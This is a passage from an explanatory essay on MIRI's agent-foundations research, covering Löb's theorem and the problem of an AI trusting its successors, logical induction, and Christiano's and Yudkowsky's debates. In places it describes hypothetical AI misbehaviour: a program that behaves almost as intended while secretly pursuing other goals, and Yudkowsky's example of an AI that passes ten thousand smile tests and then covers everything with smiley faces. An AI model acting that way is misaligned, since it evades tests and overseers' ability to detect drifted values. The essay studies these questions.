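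The difficulty starts when an update may also change the replacement mechanism. The system then has to require a proof that the update and every later update it might allow are safe. Writing that proof means reasoning about what follows from other proofs, including ones nobody has written yet.

### Löb's theorem

The German mathematician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a formal system has very little room for this sort of self-trust. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement "$T$ proves $\varphi$", and $T \vdash \varphi$ for the fact that it does. Löb's theorem says:

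$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

In words, $T$ can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true" only about statements that it can already prove outright.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. If we add to $T$ the assumption that $\varphi$ is false, the enlarged system can prove that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. This is equivalent to the enlarged system being consistent, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. Since assuming that $\varphi$ is false leads to a contradiction in $T$, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

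Now suppose the operating system reasons in $T$ about a new version that also acts only on proofs in $T$. Let $D(b)$ mean "the new version does $b$" and $S(b)$ mean "$b$ does not overwrite the file".

1. The old version can read the new version's code and prove $D(b) \to \Box S(b)$. The new version does nothing without a proof that it is safe.
2. To approve the new version, the old one needs $D(b) \to S(b)$ for every action $b$.
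3. The first line gives the second if $T$ also proves $\Box S(b) \to S(b)$ for every $b$.
4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves $\Box S(b) \to S(b)$ only if it already proves $S(b)$.
5. Let $b$ be the action of overwriting the file. $T$ proves that this $b$ is unsafe, simply from the definition. If the third line held for it, $T$ would also prove that it is safe. $T$ would then contain a contradiction, and a system with a contradiction proves every statement whatever.

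The old version can't approve the new one on the general ground that whatever the new one proves safe is safe. It can approve the new one by proving in advance that each of its actions is safe, but that defeats the purpose of building something cleverer. If someone gives the old version an axiom saying that everything it proves is true, it can prove that any update is safe, including one that wipes the disk.

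Nothing is wrong with the new version in this story. An outside engineer who trusts arithmetic would accept that whatever $T$ proves is true, but this cannot be proved in $T$ itself. The old version therefore errs by rejecting an update that would have been fine, rather than by installing an unsafe one.

### Paying for trust

A system can trust a weaker one. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the axiom that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same axiom about $T_1$, and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because no system in the sequence has an axiom saying that whatever it proves itself is true. Alan Turing studied such sequences in 1939, and the logician Solomon Feferman took the work much further in 1962. An operating system that reasons in $T_3$ can approve an update that reasons in $T_2$, which can approve one that reasons in $T_1$. After three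 updates the system has reached $T_0$ and can approve nothing more in this way.

The tower can start at a billion instead of three, and in 2016 a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy suggested that agents might get by on some such finite supply. Soares agreed that this helps in a sense. But he said that nobody at MIRI was planning to run arithmetical agents. They wanted to understand why the best available models of abstract reasoning could not handle self-reference, and choosing a bigger number would not explain that. The adviser also suggested that an agent could improve one component at a time, provided that the components met some fairly weak conditions. Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it did not help.

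Researchers also found a "consistency waterfall", which lets the chain of trust continue forever. According to *Vingean Reflection*, an essay on the subject's open problems, this method still requires the agent to change its reasoning at every step to remain trustworthy to its past self. Such an agent cannot rely on a calculation by an exact copy of itself. This is an odd limitation for an agent meant to reason well, since people routinely accept a sum that a colleague with the same training has checked.

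Fallenstein's idea, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same written rules. The rules include a number $\kappa$ (the Greek letter kappa) whose size is left unspecified. If a successor proves a statement about $\kappa$, its predecessor may conclude the same statement about $\kappa - 1$, provided that $\kappa$ is greater than zero. Suppose the successor proves that "the file is safe for the next $\kappa$ updates". The predecessor may conclude only that the file is safe for $\kappa - 1$ updates after the successor is built, but building the successor was also an update, so the total is still $\kappa$. No agent in the chain can prove that $\kappa$ is greater than zero, which keeps Löb's theorem from making the rule contradictory. The guarantee covers any finite number of updates, and nobody has to choose the number in advance.

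### The tower in a theorem prover

In 2015 Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a related idea, called model polymorphism, in HOL4, one of the HOL family of theorem provers. According to MIRI's announcement of the paper, Kumar and other collaborators had already described HOL inside HOL, so that the prover could treat its own formulas and proofs as mathematical objects. Fallenstein and Kumar called the described logic "inner HOL" and the logic describing it "outer HOL".

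The earlier work included a proof that inner HOL is sound, meaning that anything it proves is true in every model, where a model is a mathematical structure in which the axioms hold. Soundness alone doesn't establish that the statement is true in the ordinary sense, because a formula can mean something unintended in a strange model. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that takes a statement of outer HOL, translates it into inner HOL, and builds a model in which the translation means exactly what the original meant. For each statement, the program also generates a proof that the meanings match. Together with soundness, this proof gives a principle of the desired form, that if inner HOL proves the translation, then the original is true.

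Outer HOL needs the assumption that a large enough model exists, because Gödel's theorem prevents HOL from proving this by itself. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sizes by the usual operations of set theory. The standard axioms do not prove that one exists, but set theorists often assume it.

With one such cardinal, outer HOL can trust proofs that use only the ordinary axioms. It can't yet trust proofs that themselves assume a cardinal, which a second round of updates would need. With two, one larger than the other, it can trust proofs that assume one. In general, $n + 1$ nested cardinals justify trust in proofs that assume $n$. The final form of the principle covers all the levels at once. Write $L(t)$ for the assumption that there are $t$ such cardinals nested one inside another (the exact definition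 also has a condition at level zero), and $\mathit{Safe}(t, v)$ for the claim that version $v$, with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for $t$ updates. Then for every $v$:

$$\text{if HOL proves } \forall t\; \big(L(t) \to \mathit{Safe}(t, v)\big), \text{ then } \forall t\; \big(L(t+1) \to \mathit{Safe}(t, v)\big)$$

Suppose, for example, that the engineers want the operating system's first version to be safe through three updates and are willing to assume three nested cardinals. They check by ordinary means that the first version leaves the file alone until it replaces itself. The first version installs a second only if given a proof that, for every $t$, $t$ cardinals are enough to make the second version safe through $t$ updates. The engineers set $t = 2$ in the principle and conclude, from the three cardinals and the existence of the proof, that the second version is safe through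 the two remaining updates. The second version can require the same kind of proof about a third, so its replacement rule does not have to be weaker than the first one's.

For an unlimited number of updates, the engineers must assume $L(t)$ for every $t$. That holds if there is a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption that also has a respectable history in set theory. The file's safety depends on such large infinite sets only because assuming they exist guarantees that proofs can be relied on. Any reasoner that vouches for its own logic has to get that assurance from outside the logic.

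### What the software did

The program is about 1,800 lines long, plus roughly 1,000 lines of supporting proofs, and it does what Fallenstein and Kumar described. For a given statement, it produces a theorem, checked by HOL4, that if the statement is provable then it is true, under the stated assumption. It does this even for false statements, because the theorem establishes only what would follow if a proof existed, and so doesn't show that any update is safe.

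Fallenstein and Kumar did not build an operating system. *Safe* is a placeholder for any relation between two numbers, and their concrete example was that one number is not the other plus one. They left "a self-modifying, self-verifying system" to future work. The external reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) thought the project high in both risk and reward, and pointed out that it had no case study. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had described HOL's proof system inside HOL but apparently had not written a checker there that could be run on an actual proof, and a self-updating program would seem to need one.

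Soares accepted this account. MIRI had said the next goal was to build, inside HOL, toy models of agents that reason using model polymorphism. Kumar led the follow-on project with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on risks from technology. By September 2016 the work had been "slow going", in Soares's words, because HOL itself had rough edges and needed further development.

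Milawa, another theorem prover, already did something closer to what the operating system was meant to do. It can replace its entire proof checker with a new one if someone first proves to the old checker that the new one will accept only statements that were already provable. This condition avoids Löb's theorem because the old checker never has to establish that any statement is true. However, it limits the new checker to proving the same things as the old one, though perhaps faster. Fallenstein and Kumar thought their approach might allow a version of HOL in which the new checker only has to be correct, so it could prove more than the old one.

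### Why logic?

Soares wrote in 2016 that practical systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based", and that building them out of reflective theorem provers was "in no way the goal". The discussion of cardinals above may well give the opposite impression, that MIRI expected advanced AI to run on formal proof.

Soares said the researchers used logic because it was the tool they had. They wanted to understand how a reasoner should think about computations too long for it to carry out, especially when one of those computations is the reasoner itself. Mathematicians already had a precise language for statements such as "this program outputs 7" and a large body of theory about how such statements relate to one another, but nothing comparable for reasoning that falls short of proof. He said MIRI would gladly use better tools when they became available, and that its work on uncertainty about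 mathematics was an attempt to make them.

The theorem prover had two more practical purposes. One was to test ideas, since writing an idea out as code can expose gaps that an argument on paper hides. The other was to interest developers of verification software in self-modifying programs, because Soares doubted that they would otherwise develop the tools that safety-critical parts of an advanced AI might need.

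Of these reasons, the availability of tools best explains why the problem was studied in formal logic, but it does not show that the same problem arises outside logic. Löb's theorem applies to systems that prove statements. A reasoner that considers a statement 99% likely has not proved it, and may not need the unconditional self-trust that the theorem rules out.

### Christiano's objection

Christiano's essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, on Arbital, develops this objection. He accepted that the puzzle was a real logical problem. If an agent cannot trust its own reasoning, it is hard to say why it should value even its continued existence, since its future self will rely on the same reasoning. But he was not convinced that the problem mattered much for safety.

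Suppose, he argued, that an AI shares our values, can estimate any quantity as well as we can, and is considering whether to build a successor. How much good the successor would do is one such quantity, so by assumption the AI will not predictably overestimate or underestimate it. The AI will therefore build the successor if and only if that is a good idea. Researchers will have to solve the rest of the problem on the way to human-level AI anyway, or they can leave it to such an AI afterwards.

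Christiano thought that people trust themselves because experience has shown them to be fairly reliable, not because they hold an axiom that says so. He compared an agent's own judgements to a wise colleague's opinion, which is evidence, perhaps strong evidence, that further evidence can outweigh. If he learns both that he had given some claim a 49% chance and that the claim is true, he just believes the claim. On this view a reasoner never needs the principle that everything it concludes is true, so it doesn't matter that Löb's theorem rules that principle out.

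A defender of MIRI's approach could say that ordinary reliability is not enough for a system that rewrites itself repeatedly, because a small chance of error at each step adds up. Christiano replied that talk of billions of changes was misleading and suggested counting in tens. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply a system's efficiency more than thirteenfold, and by then it can redo the earlier work much better. Earlier versions could also watch later ones operate, and most bugs would not produce the kind of program he considered dangerous, one that behaves almost exactly as intended while secretly working towards something else.

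Another worry was that an AI that mistakenly rejects some valid pattern of argument might design successors that reject it too. Christiano also doubted this, because a good predictor will adopt any pattern that improves its predictions, whether or not its designers put it there.

### What MIRI answered

One of Open Philanthropy's advisers endorsed Christiano's position in 2016, and Soares agreed with most of what the adviser wrote. He too expected that principled reasoning with probabilities would avoid the trouble, and he noted that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. But he regarded this as an intuition that somebody still had to turn into a theory. The tricks behind results like Löb's, in which a statement refers to the reasoner's own verdict on it, also work outside logic. A researcher who wants a system to reason sensibly about itself would benefit from knowing which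 kinds of self-reference are reliable and which break down. Soares said MIRI had recently had some success with this in the paper that became *Logical Induction*.

The two men agreed more about the logic than about what to do about it. Soares attributed most of the remaining disagreement to two judgements. Compared with Open Philanthropy's advisers, he thought it would be harder to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he thought basic research was more likely to influence what kind of system came first. Neither judgement follows from Löb's theorem or anything else in the tiling papers.

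Christiano's argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but it assumes an AI that estimates every quantity as well as people do. Such an AI will, almost by definition, also estimate the value of its successors well. Christiano did not explain how it would treat the output of its own reasoning as evidence. He wanted to understand this and thought it needed different techniques. If so, studying how a theorem prover could approve its successors was a poor way to find the answer.

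### Tiling without proofs

In 2019, *Embedded Agency* presented the problem as one of several obstacles for agents that have to reason about themselves as physical things.

A positive result for probabilistic reasoners took longer than the confidence of 2016 might suggest. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) recall that Armstrong observed in 2013, the year of the tiling paper, that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. He did not show that such agents would preserve themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it saw its current evidence.

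Christiano was right that the obstacle comes from relying on proof and need not affect agents that reason in other ways. But as Soares correctly pointed out, it had not yet been proved that those agents could trust their successors. Twelve years after Armstrong's remark, the positive results were still sketches that dealt with idealised agents.

People with no interest in Löb's theorem have also asked whether an AI should trust its successors. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) applies the familiar arguments for why people should fear more capable AI to an AI that is considering improving itself. If it cannot be sure of aligning the improved version, it has the same reason to be afraid, and Salib expects that AIs able to improve themselves will probably see this and hold back. He allows for exceptions, such as an AI that cannot recognise the danger or one that has solved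 the alignment problem for itself. His argument is informal and does not concern the limits of proof. His AI hesitates because its successor might have different goals, whereas the agent in the tiling paper cannot approve even a successor with the same goals.

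## How should a reasoner set odds on mathematical claims it cannot yet settle?

Soares wanted a theory of reasoners that trust themselves without proof. Such a theory first needs an account of how a reasoner can be unsure about mathematics. Someone who has not worked out the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi and knows no shortcut should put the chance that it is a 7 at about one in ten, but ordinary probability theory does not allow that answer.

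The trouble comes from the rule that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. In formal logic, every statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", implies every fact of arithmetic. So if the digit is a 7, a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016). If the digit is not a 7, the same argument forces the odds of a 7 to zero. I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950.

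A reasoner can be unsure of a mathematical fact, such as a distant digit of pi, even though thinking alone would settle it. MIRI's researchers called this logical uncertainty. It differs from uncertainty about a coin tossed in another room, because nobody can work out how the coin landed just by thinking. Logical uncertainty matters for AI because it covers claims about what a long-running program will output.

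One obvious fix is to enforce the rule only after someone has proved that A implies B. Ian Hacking proposed a version of this in 1967, and Christiano another in 2014. But the reasoner needs odds before the proof is found, and this fix does not determine what they should be.

### Odds that respect logic

Odds are "coherent" if every theorem gets probability 1 and the probabilities of claims that exclude each other add up properly. No program can compute coherent odds for arithmetic, because it would have to give probability 1 to the correct output of every program that ever finishes. In 2012 Demski described a procedure whose odds become coherent in the limit of infinite time. A procedure can meet this standard and still give silly odds along the way, since it may assign a claim any probability until it finds a proof.

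Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, asked for more. They considered endless lists of claims that a computer can write down quickly, even if each claim takes a very long time to prove. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so that the time needed to reach the $n$th claim grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. If $M_n(\varphi)$ is the probability given to $\varphi$ at stage $n$, they required that:

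- the probability of a contradiction tends to 0;
- if each claim on a list implies the next, then $M_n(\varphi_n)$ settles down to some value;
- if exactly one of $\varphi_n$, $\psi_n$ and $\chi_n$ is true for every $n$, then $M_n(\varphi_n) + M_n(\psi_n) + M_n(\chi_n)$ tends to 1.

The condition on triples requires the reasoner to pick up patterns instead of waiting for each proof. If the first list contains only theorems and the other two contain only contradictions, exactly one claim in each triple is true, so the three probabilities must approach a total of 1. The contradictions' probabilities approach 0, so the probability of the $n$th theorem at stage $n$ must approach 1, however long its proof is.

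Garrabrant and colleagues adapted Demski's procedure to show that this is possible. Their algorithm draws programs at random and reads the output of each as a list of claims. It accepts the list if it can find no conflict with the claims it has already accepted, and otherwise rejects the whole list. The probability of a claim is the chance that the algorithm accepts it. But they conceded that a reasoner could meet all their conditions and still not assign a probability of 10% to the claim that the $10^{100}$th digit of pi is a 7.

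### Odds that follow the record

A second paper from the same month, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), addressed the 10% and left logic aside. It considers a predictor that uses the results of small computations to predict the results of larger ones. The predictor has a set of forecasters it can copy and must learn which ones are good. Larger computations take longer to finish, so a forecaster may make a great many predictions before anyone can check them.

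An example with coin tosses shows how delayed feedback can mislead the usual forecasting methods. The forecasters must predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and they learn how a coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. The penalty for each prediction is the square of the error. A sensible forecaster always says 50% and gets a penalty of 0.25 each time. A gambler always says heads is certain, and gets no penalty for heads and a penalty of 1 for tails. If the first three coins land tails, the gambler's total penalty is 111 and the sensible forecaster's is 27.75. If the fourth coin then lands heads, its thousand predictions add nothing to the gambler's total and 250 to the sensible forecaster's, so the gambler is now ahead, with 111 against 277.75. The lead can keep switching like this forever, and a predictor that follows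 whoever has the lowest total will keep being misled.

Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on predictions spaced so that each result arrives before the next prediction. One lucky toss can then no longer give the gambler a thousand wins, and over many tosses its total penalty is about twice its rival's. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if one of EvOp's forecasters is optimal on a series of outcomes, EvOp's own predictions on that series become optimal too. (A reviewer found a gap in the proof, which Taylor later filled.) The proof covers random outcomes, and the team could only argue informally that the result should extend to computations, whose outputs are fixed. They also wrote that calling their limits on the waiting time "weak" was an understatement, and that they had no reason to expect EvOp's probabilities for a claim and its opposite to add to 1.

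### Why the two methods clash

Soares thought neither paper particularly compelling on its own, but he was interested that the simple methods for respecting logic "don't mesh very well" with the simple methods for learning frequencies.

The logical method discards a program for a single provable mistake. A program that predicts "not 7" for every digit of pi will be right nine times in ten, but the method discards it at the first 7. The surviving programs agree on every digit checked so far but may predict anything for the next one, and the method does nothing to bring the share that predict a 7 close to one tenth.

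EvOp tolerates mistakes because it scores forecasters on their record, but it never checks its predictions against each other. If none of its forecasters is optimal, it could copy one of them on "this program outputs 1" and another on "this program does not output 1", and give 70% to both. Adjusting the odds afterwards to sum to 100% would change odds that EvOp had learned from past results, with no guarantee that the new ones would be better.

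### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction*, published that September, gets both kinds of good behaviour from a single requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a stock market with a stock for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth \$1 if it is true and nothing if false. Each day, the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents on day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi) = 0.75$, means the reasoner gives $\varphi$ a 75% chance of being true. A slow source of proofs also publishes more theorems each day. By day $n$, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

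A trader is a rule that sets each day's order based on the prices so far. Its strategy for day $n$ must be computable in time polynomial in $n$, and the size of its orders must vary continuously with the prices, so it cannot switch suddenly from buying to selling.

Nobody will ever prove or refute some of the sentences, so the traders cannot always wait for a payout. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's holdings in every "plausible" world. A world labels each sentence true or false. It is plausible on day $n$ if its labels fit together under "and", "or" and "not" and it makes everything published by that day true. If $T_i$ stands for the trades of day $i$, counting both shares and cash, the trader's possible net worths over all time are

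$$\left\{\ \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big)\ :\ n \ge 1,\ \ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n\ \right\}$$

where $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ is the value of the holdings in world $\mathbb{W}$. The trader exploits the market if these numbers never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, the proof appears on day 10, and a trader buys one share a day.

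| Day | Paid so far | Lowest plausible value of shares | Lowest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | \$4.50 | \$0 | −\$4.50 |
| 10 | \$5 | \$10 | +\$5 |
| 100 | \$50 | \$100 | +\$50 |
| 1,000 | \$500 | \$1,000 | +\$500 |

The trader never risks more than \$4.50, and its profit grows without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor. The price in a logical inductor would have to rise towards \$1. A gambler who doubles the stake after every loss does not count as exploiting a market, because the gambler's possible losses have no limit.

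Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" has a proof but neither $\varphi$ nor $\psi$ does. A trader buys ten shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for \$5 in total. Once the proof of "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" appears, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least \$10. If the reasoner keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the trade forever.

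The idea adapts an old defence of probability theory by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. They argued that if a person's odds break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can sell that person a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard in mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows a theorem that the customer doesn't can always construct one. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore protect the reasoner only against efficiently computable betting strategies. They took some inspiration from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had argued in 2013 that any answer to the problem must consider how much computing a task needs.

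### Finding the prices

The main theorem is that a computer can produce such prices for any source of proofs. This seems circular, because the prices have to withstand the traders and the traders react to the prices. A sentence can even refer to its own price. Let $\chi$ be "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, $\chi$ is true and everyone should buy. If it is 60 cents, $\chi$ is false and everyone should sell. If a trader bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any price of 50 cents or more, the market could not settle at any price.

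This is why a trader's orders have to vary smoothly with the price. A trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must then do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can post that price. To handle all the traders at once, Garrabrant and colleagues combine them into one "supertrader", adding more each day, and choose prices at which it would not trade.

### What follows from the criterion

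The paper proves most of its results by showing that if the prices lacked some good property, an efficient trader could exploit the flaw to make unlimited money. Suppose the price of a sentence kept swinging between below 40 cents and above 60 cents. A trader could buy one share each time the price was low and sell it each time the price was high, making at least 20 cents per swing with very little at risk. The price of every sentence must therefore settle down, and similar arguments show that the final prices are coherent.

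The more interesting results concern what happens before then. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and takes vastly longer to run on each new input. For all large enough $n$, a logical inductor will be nearly certain by day $n$ that the output for input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2, even if that run will not finish until long afterwards. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start believing new ones before he could prove them. The inductor's probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 will also come to add up to about 1, as the logical half of the April work required.

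By the same criterion, if no efficient method can predict certain far-off digits of pi, a logical inductor learns to give about 10% to each claim that one of them is a 7. Otherwise, a trader could profit in the long run by buying these claims at 5 cents or selling them at 20. The probabilities also tend to match how often claims turn out to be true, so about 80% of the claims given a probability near 80% are true, provided that this proportion converges. It may not converge when many claims depend on the same fact. For example, if a billion claims in a row all depend on one unpredictable digit, 50% is the right probability for each, but either all of them will be true or all of them will be false.

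A logical inductor also never settles on a price of 0 or 1 for a claim that its axioms leave undecided. If such a price sank towards zero, a trader could exploit it by buying one share for 50 cents when the price dropped below 50 cents, another for 25 cents when it dropped below 25, and so on. The trader would never spend more than \$1 in total but would collect endless shares, each of which might be worth \$1. The same holds for whole theories with infinitely many axioms, which is harder to achieve. A reasoner that gave even, independent odds to twenty axioms would put the chance that all of them are true at about one in a million, and for infinitely many axioms the chance would be zero. According to Soares, a straightforward use of Solomonoff induction, the theory behind AIXI's weighting of programs, fails on ordinary arithmetic for this reason.

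Garrabrant and colleagues listed seventeen features that they or earlier writers had wanted in such a reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have only two, that a computer can run it and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and proved that ten more follow. This is good evidence that the no-exploitation criterion captures something real, especially since several of the ten go back to work from the 1950s and 1960s. No algorithm could have all seventeen, because one of the others requires a reasoner to become certain of a general rule as it sees every instance of it, and no computable method can do this while also becoming coherent in the limit.

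### What the reasoner believes about itself

Löb's theorem prevents an agent that relies on proof from accepting all its own conclusions in advance. A logical inductor can come close to doing so with probabilities. It learns accurate beliefs about its own current odds. Traders cannot react to very small differences in price, so the inductor can keep them from profiting even on the sentence $\chi$ by holding its price very near 50 cents.

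It also trusts its future odds more than its present ones. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later give a claim at least 90%, it gives the claim about 90% or more today. This is close to Christiano's picture of one's own judgement as the opinion of a wise colleague.

This gives Soares part of the theory he asked for by showing that probabilistic self-trust can be made precise without contradiction. But the result is about the later beliefs of the same market. It does not settle whether an agent should build a successor with a redesigned program or different goals, and a logical inductor does not choose actions. The 2025 sketches by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport deal with agents that choose actions.

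### What the theorem does not give

Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "ultimately impractical". The polynomial-time limit applies to the traders, not to the reasoner that has to set prices against all of them. A "day" is a step in the calculation, and the reasoner gets more computing power with each step. Learning a pattern "in a timely manner" means that, for any margin of error, the logical inductor's odds on the $n$th claim are within that margin by day $n$ for every $n$ beyond some $N$. They put no limit on how large $N$ can be.

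The criterion also doesn't guarantee anything on a particular date. If someone set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor. The same is true if they ruined its prices for the first billion days, because a trader can make only a limited profit from a finite number of bad days. So a person who knew only that a machine met the criterion could not rely on the odds it gave today. A particular algorithm might do much better than the criterion requires, but showing that would require a separate proof.

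The theorem is even further from providing a safe AI. A logical inductor has no goals, and it has no way to select which claims are worth thinking about before a decision is due. An agent that used a practical version would still need a good goal and a reason to accept correction. More accurate odds would help an agent with a bad goal just as much as one with a good goal.

### Later use

Soares reported in September 2016 that the work had already produced some new ideas in decision theory, all at a very early stage. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) restated the criterion and its main consequences more briefly.

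Later writers also built on the paper and argued with it. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the method "Garrabrant induction" and describes it as the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. That is strong praise from people working on a related problem, but the literature is small, and one remark is poor evidence of what mathematicians or computer scientists in general think.

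The same paper is more useful on what the prices mean. In a simple prediction market that paid out when someone proved a sentence, the price would be the chance of a proof, not the chance that the sentence is true. If a sentence could be neither proved nor disproved, shares in it and in its negation would both be worthless. Garrabrant's version avoids this by valuing each share by what it would be worth in plausible worlds, so the two prices can still add up to \$1 even though neither share will ever pay out.

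## What did the researchers say the mathematics was for?

A theory such as logical induction could serve at least three purposes. Researchers might hope to finish the theory and turn it into a program that is itself the AI. They might expect engineers to build the AI by other methods, and want to give them principles that explain its behavior. Or they might just be trying to understand the problem. These purposes are easy to distinguish in the case of bridges. Nobody derives a bridge from Newton's laws alone, but engineers use the laws to calculate whether a bridge will stand, and before Newton nobody could say precisely what a force was. MIRI's researchers described their work in all three ways, sometimes on the same day, and readers often failed to distinguish them.

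### Building a Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was called until 2013, set out to build a Friendly AI itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky described the design features and cognitive architecture that he thought such a machine would need. He later disowned the design, and in 2013 he called it "horrible", though still better than what other people were proposing. He said he had reached it after rejecting about ten earlier ideas.

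Yudkowsky (2006) suggested formal proof as one way an AI's goals could stay stable while it changed its own code many times. His chapter, drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), used computer chips as the model. Proving a chip correct takes both people and software. Software checks each step reliably, but there are too many possibilities for it to search without human guidance. An AI that could both guide the search and check the steps might invent large changes to its own code and verify them with extreme reliability.

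Ordinary reliability would not be enough to preserve a system's goals through many changes. If each change had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the goals, they would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand changes.

Yudkowsky began the same chapter by warning that the greatest danger of AI was that people would decide too early that they understood it, so the worry about confusion dates from the same time as the talk of proof. But he also seems to have expected that enough understanding would let people construct a mind from first principles. In another piece from 2006, he wrote that success at artificial general intelligence would take enough mastery of rationality to build "a complete working rationalist out of toothpicks and rubber bands". Rice and Manheim (2022) quote the remark in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, a survey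 of the arguments for MIRI's programme, and point out that he was talking about AI in general, not safety. Even so, people in 2008 had good grounds to conclude that the institute hoped to derive an AI from theory.

### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, six months after MIRI turned to mathematics, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met to discuss strategy with three friendly critics: Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford and later a founder of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) edited and paraphrased the transcript before publishing it, so the quotations may not be the speakers' exact words.

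Yudkowsky began by saying that the institute's old mission was to "just go do it", because civilisation was not dealing with the problem. He had never had much hope of handing a careless AI project a set of results thirty years later that would make its system safe, because the builders would have to design for safety from the beginning. But he added that the work did not have to happen in "MIRI's basement". Another project could do it if its members were far more worried than those of any AI project at the time.

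He expected about a tenth of the effort to go into the rule by which the AI works out what to value, and the rest into building everything else well enough that this rule kept working as the AI improved itself. Muehlhauser raised a concern about secrecy, since somebody could use the knowledge behind a Friendly AI to build an unfriendly one. That concern makes sense only if MIRI expected its theory to be useful for building an AI.

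Yudkowsky wanted to prove only some things about the machine. In MIRI's transcript, Amodei asks whether a Google vision system trained by statistical learning would already be unsafe. Yudkowsky replies that he would be "basically happy" to attach one to a Friendly AI, provided that people understood the learning algorithm well and the system only formed beliefs and made no decisions. He wanted much stricter standards for any part that could change the AI's purpose when it rewrote itself. The AI would reason about the outside world with probabilities, because logic describes that world badly, but the core of self-modification would be "something that always works, because it is like theorem-proving".

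Steinhardt asked why statistical testing could not give enough assurance. Yudkowsky said he trusted a statistical guarantee within its stated assumptions. If all the trials are alike and independent, a thousand successes are good evidence about the next one, but a superintelligence acting in the real world is not another trial of the same kind. He imagined an AI that makes people smile, and at first can do so only by making them happy. It passes ten thousand tests, then becomes powerful enough to produce smiley faces directly and covers everything with them.

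Steinhardt and Amodei thought this sounded like a very badly made AI. Steinhardt said that the world changes all the time, and that a system that could not cope with ordinary changes would never become powerful enough to be a threat. Yudkowsky answered that the AI in his example understood that smiles are not happiness, and that the programmers were mistaken about what it was trying to do. He thought that false beliefs tend to get corrected because "reality bites back". An AI that thinks things fall upwards will soon fail at whatever it tries, but one whose values have changed by a tenth can go on succeeding with no sign that anything is wrong. This is a good answer to the claim that competence brings safety, but it doesn't show that theorems would work better than tests, because someone still has to specify what the theorem should guarantee.

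Karnofsky thought MIRI was starting too early. He agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard, perhaps harder than Yudkowsky thought, and for that reason he wanted to wait until researchers had better tools, including advanced systems they could experiment with. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to know exactly what problem they were solving first, and he doubted anyone who hoped to rely on improvised methods and human supervision before knowing what an ideal solution would look like.

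Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI needed to overcome the obstacle to self-trust that Löb's theorem posed in the tiling paper before it could build a safe AI. Yudkowsky told him that he valued the problem because it was "crisp enough that other people can work on". He thought it quite possible that the eventual theory of AI would never run into it. He said it would be "kind of sad but still plausible" if the work taught nobody anything about how a mind reasons about itself. Steinhardt had heard him say several times that the obstacle was not a big one, and had always taken this to mean that it was small but still had to be overcome. Yudkowsky could not understand why the point was so hard to get across, when he had put explicit disclaimers in writing.

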